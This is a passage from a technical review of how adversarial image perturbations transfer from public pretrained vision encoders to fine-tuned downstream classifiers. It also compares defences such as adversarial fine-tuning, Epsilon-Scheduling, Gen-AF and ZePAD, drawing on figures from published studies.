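This experiment probably overstates how much vulnerability a typical downstream model inherits. The USPS networks had only 74 training images, so fine-tuning may have changed the weights very little. Both tasks also use the same ten digits, so the fine-tuned network could start from the attacker's output layer as well as the encoder. By contrast, a developer who builds on SimCLR or DINO has to train a new output layer.

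Starting from the same pretrained network did not always help the attacker. In one case, the attacker's network classified house numbers and the target classified synthetic digits, and both had been fine-tuned from a network trained on MNIST. Relative to a direct attack, the attack transferred less well to this target than to a network trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST was too different from the two later datasets. Fine-tuning the attacker's network on 604,000 house-number images may also have erased much of what it shared with the target.

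### Separately trained encoders of one design

For encoders like those in most of the studies above, the closest test is by Zhou and colleagues, who used AdvEncoder to make universal perturbations on one encoder and applied them to models built on another. All the encoders were ResNet18 networks, but the source and target weights were trained separately. The targets were traffic-sign classifiers built on encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The source encoders were pretrained with different methods from the targets' and, in half of the tests, on CIFAR10 instead of ImageNet.

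Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers effectively across both datasets and methods. They show the transfer rates only in charts, but their main results provide a baseline. When the attacker used the target's own encoder on the same task, with the same surrogate images, the success rate averaged 71.9% over the fourteen methods and ranged from 64.3% to 82.4%. If attacks using other encoders averaged 60%, having the right weights would add only about 12 points, but if they averaged 30%, it would add about 42. The attack could be said to transfer in either case, so the paper's conclusion doesn't settle how much the attacker gains from the right encoder. It does show that some of the 71.9% probably has nothing to do with inheritance.

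In their 2024 study of a defence, Zhou and colleagues again considered an attacker who lacks the victim's encoder. They made AdvEncoder perturbations on ten kinds of encoder and tested them on models fine-tuned with the defence from other encoders. Perturbations were harder to defend against when the two encoders had the same pretraining dataset, so separately trained encoders seem to share more weaknesses when they have learned from the same images. But the study tested only defended models and again reported the rates only in charts, and the perturbations that are hardest to defend against may not be the ones that transfer best to ordinary models.

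In a much larger study, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 models from 21 kinds of public encoder and compared about 20,000 pairs, each with an attacker's model and a target model. Both models in every pair came from the same encoder, so the study can show which further information helps an attacker who already has the encoder, but not what the encoder itself contributes.

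One of its experiments compares two attackers, but it doesn't fill this gap because both had access to the target's public encoder. The first attacker had the encoder, and the second knew everything about the target except its fine-tuned weights. The first did at least as well on average. The second attacker's models had also started from that encoder, a ResNet-50 pretrained with SwAV, and differed from the targets only in the batch size used for training.

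Arakelyan and colleagues also found that attacking the encoder alone beat an attack that used only the model's answers to queries. They allowed that attack only ten queries per image, although they note that such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. Attacking an unrelated encoder would have been a more useful comparison, since that also requires no queries.

### Detectors built on CLIP, Swin and DINOv2

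The clearest published figures come from *Backbone is All You Need*, the 2026 study of synthetic-image detectors with frozen encoders. The table shows how often perturbations made on each encoder fooled each detector, counting only images the detector had classified correctly. All perturbations had a budget of 8/255.

| Source of the perturbation | CLIP detector (%) | Swin detector (%) | DINOv2 detector (%) |
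|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 | about 56 | 8–10 |
| Swin | about 56 | 99 | 8–10 |
| DINOv2 | 31 | 28 | 56 |
| Direct attack on the detector | 100 | 100 | 62 |

For every detector, the attack success rate was highest when the attacker used the encoder that detector was built on. Against the CLIP detector, the rate with CLIP's encoder was 44 points higher than with Swin and 69 points higher than with DINOv2. Against the DINOv2 detector, the matching encoder had an advantage of 46 to 48 points, close to the 44-point gap for CLIP, although the success rates were far lower. The DINOv2 detector resists even direct attacks fairly well, which partly explains its low rates under transferred attacks.

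DINOv2 is also a weaker source of transferable attacks than the other two encoders. Comparing the encoders in pairs removes much of this difference. The average rate for matching encoders then exceeds the average for mismatched ones by about 44 points for CLIP and Swin, 58 for CLIP and DINOv2, and 59 for Swin and DINOv2.

For the CLIP detector, having the right encoder helped an attacker more than knowing how the developers trained the detector. In other tests in the paper, an attacker who had the right CLIP encoder but used different training images succeeded 85% of the time. The rate was 70% when the attacker also did not know how the developers had altered their training images. In the tests with mismatched encoders, the attacker had the right training images and alterations, but perturbations from Swin fooled the CLIP detector only about 56% of the time.

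Transfer also depended on the strength of the attack. A simpler attack, adapted from Arakelyan and colleagues, fooled the CLIP detector 50% of the time using the detector's own encoder. The paper's stronger attack fooled it slightly more often using Swin, an encoder with a different architecture and separately trained weights. Comparing only these two results would have shown no sign that the detector inherited vulnerability from its encoder.

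The matching encoder's advantage also comes from more than its weights. CLIP, Swin and DINOv2 differ in training data and objective, and Swin has a different transformer architecture. A second CLIP encoder, trained in the same way from different starting weights, would probably have transferred better to the CLIP detector than Swin did, making the gap smaller than 44 points. The paper also gives no rates for random noise, which matters because the detector has only two answers, and a disturbance that pushes every image towards one of them can fool it on many images.

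*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* groups many pairs of detectors by what they have in common. For one of its two attacks, the average success rate was 33% between detectors that both started from face-recognition models and 27% between detectors that both started from ImageNet models. Between the two groups, it was 6% in one direction and 12% in the other. Two detectors can have the same kind of pretraining without sharing any weights, for instance if their architectures differ, so some of the higher success within each group may come from similar pretraining data.

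### How much to credit to the weights

For frozen encoders, shared weights probably account for much of the measured transfer, but not all of it. In the detector study, changing the encoder removed 43% to 86% of the success rate, depending on the pair. These figures probably overstate the effect of the weights alone, since the encoders also differed in design and training. The success rates of 99% and 100% with matching encoders bias the figures downward, because rates that high leave almost no room to measure any further advantage.

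In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, full fine-tuning removed most of the effect of a perturbation made on DINOv2. The frozen and fine-tuned models had the same architecture and pretraining images, so the attack must have depended heavily on details of the weights that fine-tuning changed. It would probably have failed against a separately trained encoder too.

Attacks that survive full fine-tuning are harder to interpret, since they may survive because they depend little on the encoder's particular weights. Ban and Dong's perturbation, for example, targets the first layer, where networks mainly respond to lines and edges. Separately trained encoders may well learn similar responses there, in which case the perturbation would also work on models that share no weights with the attacker's encoder.

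The evidence therefore does not show how much inherited weights contributed to the high error rates reported for fully fine-tuned models by Ban and Dong and by Zheng and colleagues. Of the experiments here, only the digit experiment compares fully fine-tuned networks with unrelated ones of the same design, and its networks were small and barely fine-tuned. Hu and colleagues compared CLIP encoders with ImageNet classifiers on larger systems, but several of the targets shared no weights with either source.

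A better estimate of how much transfer depends on shared weights would require no new pretraining. Ban and Dong's SimCLRv2 and MoCo ResNet-50s have the same architecture and pretraining images, as do Zheng and colleagues' three encoders. Within each group, researchers could apply each encoder's perturbations to the models fine-tuned from the others, at a budget small enough to keep error rates below the collapse level.

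## Robust pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning as defences

An encoder's publisher can defend against these attacks by training the encoder to resist perturbations before release, which may help everyone who builds on it. The developer of a downstream model can instead harden the model during fine-tuning, without the publisher's help. Most defences of both kinds use adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images.

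### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training combines two nested problems. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* writes them, for fine-tuning, as

min over θ̂ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ, θ̂) ],

where L is the classification loss on an image x with label y, θ stands for the frozen weights and θ̂ for the weights that training may change. In full fine-tuning θ̂ contains every weight, and in linear probing only those of the head. For each batch of images, training does two things:

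1. It searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss of the current model. The paper uses seven steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255.
2. It updates θ̂ so that the model classifies the perturbed images correctly.

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model with each update, so each new batch needs new perturbations. With seven attack steps per training step, it takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

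The search in step 1 uses the model's own weights, so it prepares the model for direct attacks by someone who knows those weights, as well as for perturbations transferred from the public encoder. Resisting only transferred perturbations is weaker protection, because a model can learn to ignore them and still be easy to fool with perturbations computed on its own weights. Most of the experiments below test only one of these two kinds of attack.

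### Encoders made robust before release

Zheng and colleagues tested robust pretraining against transferred attacks. They used an XCiT vision transformer that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker computed the perturbations on this robust encoder. Error rates under all three attacks, including their own Downstream Transfer Attack, stayed well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. On ordinary encoders, the Downstream Transfer Attack caused average error rates of 93% to 95%.

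The LoRA models had the disadvantage of almost 10 points noted earlier even though the weights that LoRA freezes were robust here. Training on clean images does nothing to stop LoRA's additions from making the features fragile again. Zheng and colleagues do not report clean accuracies, so the robust encoder's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. They also did not attack the fine-tuned models directly.

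### Predicting how much robustness a linear head keeps

A developer who freezes a robust encoder can estimate beforehand how much robustness will carry over. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* defines an adversarial sensitivity score for this purpose:

S = (1/n) · Σ_i max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(x_i + δ) − f_θ(x_i)‖.

This is the average distance by which the worst perturbation moves an image's features. Computing it requires the encoder and some images from the new task, but no labels and no trained head. For a linear head and the usual cross-entropy loss, the paper proves that

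average rise in loss under attack ≤ 2 · (length of the longest class weight vector) · S.

The bound is loose. With an encoder adversarially pretrained on CIFAR100 and a linear head for CIFAR10, the score was 0.98 and the longest weight vector had a length of 4.4, so the loss could rise by at most 8.6. The actual rise was 0.74. The score is more useful for comparing tasks, as the next table shows. The table gives accuracies on clean and attacked images, and all attacks are direct.

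| Pretraining data | Task | Score before fine-tuning | Linear probing, clean / attacked (%) | Full fine-tuning, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 |
| CIFAR100 | Intel Image (scenes) | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
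| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |

The ImageNet encoder has a score of 1.27 on ImageNet. The score stays low on photographs of scenes, where the linear probe is robust, but rises steeply on the small images of CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST, where most or all of the robustness disappears. An encoder that is robust on its pretraining images can therefore be fragile on other images even when its weights are unchanged.

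The score doesn't predict robustness after full fine-tuning, which changes the features. Full fine-tuning removed most of the CIFAR100 encoder's robustness on two tasks. On the two tasks where the ImageNet encoder's features were already fragile, full fine-tuning produced a more robust model than linear probing did. Linear probing preserves the encoder's behaviour on the new images, robust or not.

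The paper also uses the earlier margin condition for linear heads to identify individual images whose predicted label no attack within the budget should change. For the ImageNet encoder, 56.2% of the scene images met the condition, and all of them withstood the attack. But the condition relies on the largest feature shift that an attack found, and larger shifts may exist, so meeting it is strong evidence of robustness but not a guarantee.

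### When linear probing beats full fine-tuning

In the experiments described so far, only the encoder's publisher used adversarial training. *Initialization Matters* studies what happens when the developer uses it too. It compares full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA, adapters, training only the bias terms, and visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable tokens to each layer.

With ordinary encoders, the parameter-efficient methods did badly even after adversarial training. Their accuracy under direct attack never exceeded 20% on Caltech256, and adversarial linear probing stayed below 5% on both Caltech256 and CIFAR10. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on a much larger dataset, gave no better results than starting from an ordinary ImageNet encoder.

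With a robust encoder, the best method depended on the task. The table shows results for a Swin transformer under a direct attack with a budget of 8/255. The averages cover five datasets, including CIFAR100 and a set of bird species.

| Method | CIFAR10, clean / attacked (%) | Caltech256, clean / attacked (%) | Dogs, clean / attacked (%) | Average, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.0 / 59.1 | 77.4 / 49.1 | 65.9 / 24.8 | 76.3 / 40.0 |
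| LoRA | 90.0 / 56.9 | 77.0 / 50.3 | 84.6 / 39.2 | 77.7 / 42.2 |
| Bias terms only | 90.3 / 56.9 | 79.5 / 52.4 | 87.4 / 42.8 | 79.1 / 43.7 |
| Linear probing | 84.2 / 37.3 | 81.8 / 54.5 | 91.6 / 45.5 | 79.0 / 37.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, robust head first | 94.2 / 60.9 | 83.8 / 55.4 | 91.6 / 45.6 | 84.0 / 46.3 |

Linear probing was the most robust of the six methods on Caltech256 and dog breeds. To find out why, the paper repeated the fine-tuning without adversarial training, so any remaining robustness had to come from the encoder. On Caltech256, linear probing kept at least 20 points more robustness than any other method. Adversarial training supplied only 13% of linear probing's final robustness, compared with 99% for full fine-tuning.

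Keeping the features fixed only helps if they suit the new task. Across 51 models on the five datasets, the more accurate ordinary linear probing was relative to ordinary full fine-tuning, the more robust adversarial linear probing tended to be relative to adversarial full fine-tuning (correlation 0.896). A developer could therefore run the two ordinary versions first, since they take less compute, to decide which kind of adversarial fine-tuning to use. The dogs task is an extreme case because its images come from ImageNet, on which the encoder was pretrained.

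The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI). It first trains the head by adversarial linear probing, then adversarially trains the whole model, starting with this head. This avoids the large, uninformative gradients that a randomly initialised head produces at first, which can distort the encoder's robust features. RoLI improved full fine-tuning by 7.7 points on clean images and 6.2 under attack.

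Two thirds of the improvement under attack comes from the dogs task, where the second stage seems to have contributed almost nothing. The final model there matches the linear probe both in clean accuracy and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. For LoRA, adapters and bias terms, RoLI's average gain under attack was between 0.5 and 2.2 points.

Inherited robustness also depends on the perturbation budget used in pretraining, which was 4/255 for this encoder. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the linear probe for dog breeds was 73.5% accurate, better than the other five methods with a random head. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 30.9%, and four of those five methods did better.

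### Robust models from ordinary encoders

Most public encoders were pretrained without adversarial training, so developers often have to start from one that isn't robust. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that adversarial full fine-tuning of such encoders often fails to learn the task. They tested two non-robust encoders on five datasets. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the models' clean accuracy was at least 10 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and for some it was below 10%.

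The failures began early in training. Ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy from the first epoch, but with perturbations of 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on cars and epoch 30 on aircraft. The longer this delay lasted, the worse the final model was. Strong perturbations seem to distort the pretrained features before the head has learned to use them.

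Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the model learn the task first. The budget in epoch t is

- 0 for t < T₁,
- ε · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂,
- ε for t ≥ T₂.

The 50-epoch run used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a final budget of 8/255, training uses clean images for the first quarter of the run. The budget then rises gradually, reaching 3.2/255 at epoch 22 and 8/255 at epoch 37, and stays there for the last quarter. The gradual increase is important because accuracy usually collapsed and didn't recover when the budget jumped directly from zero to its full value.

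The next table gives averages over the five datasets under a direct attack at 4/255.

| Ordinary encoder | Fixed budget, clean / attacked (%) | Scheduled budget, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 37.3 / 16.9 | 71.0 / 22.7 |
| Swin | 56.4 / 32.1 | 79.8 / 39.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 61.1 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 45.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 20.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 12.7 / 5.7 | 73.8 / 39.1 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1 / 14.4 | 80.7 / 49.1 |

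The schedule raised clean accuracy for every combination of encoder and dataset. Accuracy under attack rose in 21 of the 30 combinations and fell in the other nine, mostly on the easier tasks where a fixed budget already worked. Ngnawé and colleagues emphasise expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the limit. This measure improved in every case, but it can rise even when accuracy at the full budget falls. For the ordinary ViT on dog breeds, it rose from 36.9% to 41.6% while accuracy under the full attack fell from 20.0% to 15.7%.

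The two CLIP encoders gained the most from the schedule. With a fixed budget they were the worst starting points of the six, which agrees with the poor CLIP results in *Initialization Matters*. With the schedule, CLIP ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy under attack of the six. The earlier failures were therefore probably due more to the training procedure than to CLIP's features.

Starting from a robust encoder still makes the fine-tuned model much more robust on most tasks, but it isn't indispensable. On aircraft, the ordinary Swin with the schedule and a robust Swin with a fixed budget had almost the same clean accuracy, about 74%, but their accuracies under attack were 32.0% and 56.5%. Cars were an exception, with CLIP ConvNeXt with the schedule reaching 74.1% under attack, compared with 68.4% for a robust ConvNeXt with a fixed budget.

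### Gen-AF

Zhou and colleagues developed their 2024 defence specifically for transferred attacks. They first tested four simpler defences on a traffic-sign task, using perturbations from two universal attacks, AdvEncoder and one by Ban and Dong. An attack succeeds if the perturbation changes the predicted label.

- **Preprocessing.** They applied 19 kinds of image distortion, including blur, noise and JPEG compression. Even at the highest severity, AdvEncoder's success rate never fell below 40%. Fog and snow effects cut clean accuracy by more than 50% on average at the lowest severity.
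- **Pruning.** Removing weights had little effect on the attacks until at least 60% were gone, and by then clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%.
- **Distillation.** They trained new encoders to imitate the public ones on traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell noticeably, and the average success rate remained above 50%. An encoder that imitates the original well may also imitate its reaction to the perturbation.
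- **Adversarial training of the head alone.** As described earlier, the average success rate stayed above 50%. Clean accuracy also fell.

Gen-AF changes the encoder in two stages. The first is adversarial training with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the head. The encoder's low rate protects the pretrained features. In a test with a SimCLR encoder and STL10, raising the encoder's rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered clean accuracy from 77.8% to 56.1%, and a rate of 0.01 lowered it to 24.5%.

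This stage also preserves how images relate to each other. Let W_ij describe how close images i and j are in feature space, relative to the other images in the batch. With W for clean images and W′ for perturbed ones, the training loss includes the term

Σ_ij [ W_ij · log(W_ij / W′_ij) + (1 − W_ij) · log((1 − W_ij) / (1 − W′_ij)) ],

which is zero when the perturbation leaves all relative distances unchanged.

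The second stage recovers accuracy on clean images. Zhou and colleagues disturb the weights of one layer at a time and measure how much the loss on perturbed images increases. They then fine-tune the least sensitive 20% of the layers on clean images and freeze the rest. In the STL10 example, the two stages together reached 82.1% accuracy on clean images and 77.5% under AdvEncoder.

The table gives average accuracies before and after the defence for ten pretraining methods, each tested with a CIFAR10 and an ImageNet encoder. "Attacked" refers to the defended models under attack by AdvEncoder.

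| Task | CIFAR10 encoders: clean before / clean after / attacked (%) | ImageNet encoders: clean before / clean after / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS10 | 80.0 / 91.4 / 85.6 | 63.0 / 89.4 / 78.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 93.1 / 85.5 / 74.0 | 71.8 / 74.3 / 62.9 |
| Traffic signs | 94.9 / 99.9 / 94.2 | 89.1 / 99.6 / 95.3 |
| ImageNet20 | 57.3 / 81.4 / 72.9 | 71.9 / 79.2 / 71.1 |
| STL10 | 82.4 / 78.8 / 67.4 | 64.0 / 67.2 / 56.9 |

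Clean accuracy rises in eight of the ten comparisons, which is surprising for adversarial training. This is probably because the baseline encoders were frozen, while Gen-AF trains the encoder on the new task. The STL10 accuracies before the defence match those of the frozen encoders in the researchers' 2023 study. Ordinary full fine-tuning would also have raised clean accuracy, perhaps by more, so the table does not show how the defence itself affects clean accuracy. The table omits house numbers because the clean accuracies reported for that task are within 1.6 points of those for CIFAR10 for all twenty encoders, which suggests a copying error.

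The averages also hide some failures. An NNCLR model for ImageNet20 had 84.4% accuracy on clean images but 14.2% under Ban and Dong's attack, so the attack made at least 83% of its correct answers wrong despite the defence.

On STL10 with a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet, Gen-AF had 68.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% accuracy under AdvEncoder. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, had 50.8% and 50.7%. Standard adversarial training had 22.2% and 19.0%, similar to the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues found with a fixed perturbation budget. Gen-AF may avoid the same problem by slowing changes to the encoder instead of delaying the perturbations.

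The perturbations used to test Gen-AF all came from public encoders rather than the defended models, and the attacker never adapted to the defence. According to the published algorithm, Gen-AF also computes its training perturbations only once, before the first stage begins. Standard adversarial training recomputes them as the model changes, which makes it harder for new perturbations to succeed. Gen-AF's results are therefore evidence of protection against transferred attacks, but a direct attack could be much more effective.

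### Training on transferred perturbations

A defender can also download the public encoder, run the attacker's method on it and train on the resulting images. Zheng and colleagues did this for CIFAR10, with perturbations of up to 4/255 in training and 10/255 in testing. They trained one set of models against Ban and Dong's universal perturbation and another against their own Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA). The undefended figures below are for the fully fine-tuned models in their main experiments.

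| Encoder | Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under universal attack (%) | Accuracy under DTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | undefended | 98.6 | 80.3 | 8.1 |
| AugReg | universal | 97.7 | 97.9 | 26.3 |
| AugReg | DTA | 90.5 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| DINO | undefended | 98.8 | 91.6 | 25.2 |
| DINO | universal | 98.3 | 98.4 | 24.4 |
| DINO | DTA | 89.1 | 89.7 | 88.1 |
| MAE | undefended | 98.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
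| MAE | universal | 96.5 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| MAE | DTA | 96.4 | 93.8 | 94.5 |

Training on the universal perturbation gave no protection against DTA for the DINO encoder and little for AugReg. The models had apparently learned to ignore one pattern, which barely reduces clean accuracy and also explains why adding the pattern doesn't make them less accurate. Such a model would appear almost perfectly robust if tested only with the attack used in training.

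MAE is different, probably because both attacks exploit the weakness in its early layers.

Training on DTA images protected all three models against both attacks and lowered clean accuracy by about 8 to 10 points for AugReg and DINO and 2 points for MAE. But the attacker in these tests still used the original public encoder. The most robust CIFAR10 model in *Initialization Matters*, which started from a robust encoder, was 60.9% accurate under a direct attack with a budget of 8/255. The AugReg model trained on DTA images was 87.8% accurate under a transferred attack with a larger budget. The two models use different encoders, so the comparison is inexact, but accuracy under transferred attacks clearly doesn't show how accurate a model would be under direct ones.

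### Adding encoders the attacker does not have

ZePAD, the 2026 defence by Lei and colleagues, combines three encoders. One is the public encoder that the attacker also has, and another is a public encoder pretrained with a different method. Both receive adversarial fine-tuning. The third is an encoder that the defender trains locally with SimCLR on clean images. Each encoder has its own head, and the final answer is a weighted combination of the three. If m is the probability that a head gives its top class, its weight is proportional to

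c = m · e^{3(m − 0.5)}.

A head with m = 0.9 has c = 2.99 and a head with m = 0.5 has c = 0.5, so if one head is 90% confident and the other two are 50% confident, the first gets 75% of the total weight. Lei and colleagues expect the local encoder to be most confident on clean images and the adversarially trained ones to be most confident on attacked images.

An ablation study removed parts of the defence one at a time, using the ANIMALS10 task and a DINO encoder pretrained on CIFAR10. The attack was AdvEncoder, computed on the public DINO encoder.

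| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 85.0 | 35.5 |
| Three encoders, no adversarial training | 90.8 | 59.4 |
| Without the local encoder | 84.5 | 72.5 |
| Complete ZePAD | 91.7 | 74.7 |

Adding the other encoders, without adversarial training, provided 24 of the 39 points gained under attack. We would expect this if much of the attack's success depends on shared weights, since the perturbation was made for only one of the three encoders. The local encoder accounts for the gain in clean accuracy.

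The claim of a "zero-sacrifice" defence is based on that gain, but the gain depends on which models ZePAD is compared with. For CIFAR10 encoders, average clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR10 (93.3% to 93.6%) and STL10 (82.6% to 82.5%), where the public encoders already worked well. It rose from 66.4% to 94.6% on house numbers, where the undefended models did poorly. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary full fine-tuning reached about 97% on house numbers, though with larger encoders. ZePAD also requires the defender to train an extra encoder and run three encoders for every image.

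The clean accuracy of the SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet rose from 62.81% to 68.69% after the Gen-AF defence. Lei and colleagues claim that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but the 81.99% is the accuracy of a different SimCLR encoder, pretrained on CIFAR10, before the defence.

ZePAD is also meant to protect several tasks after a single round of adversarial fine-tuning, but the protection carries over only partly to new tasks. When that round used CIFAR10, accuracy under attack on house numbers averaged 59.5%, compared with 13.1% without a defence and 87.0% when the round used house numbers.

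In these experiments, the attacker targeted one public encoder and did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew how ZePAD works could look for a perturbation that disturbs both public encoders at once. The local encoder would be harder to attack because its weights are private and it is not derived from a public encoder.
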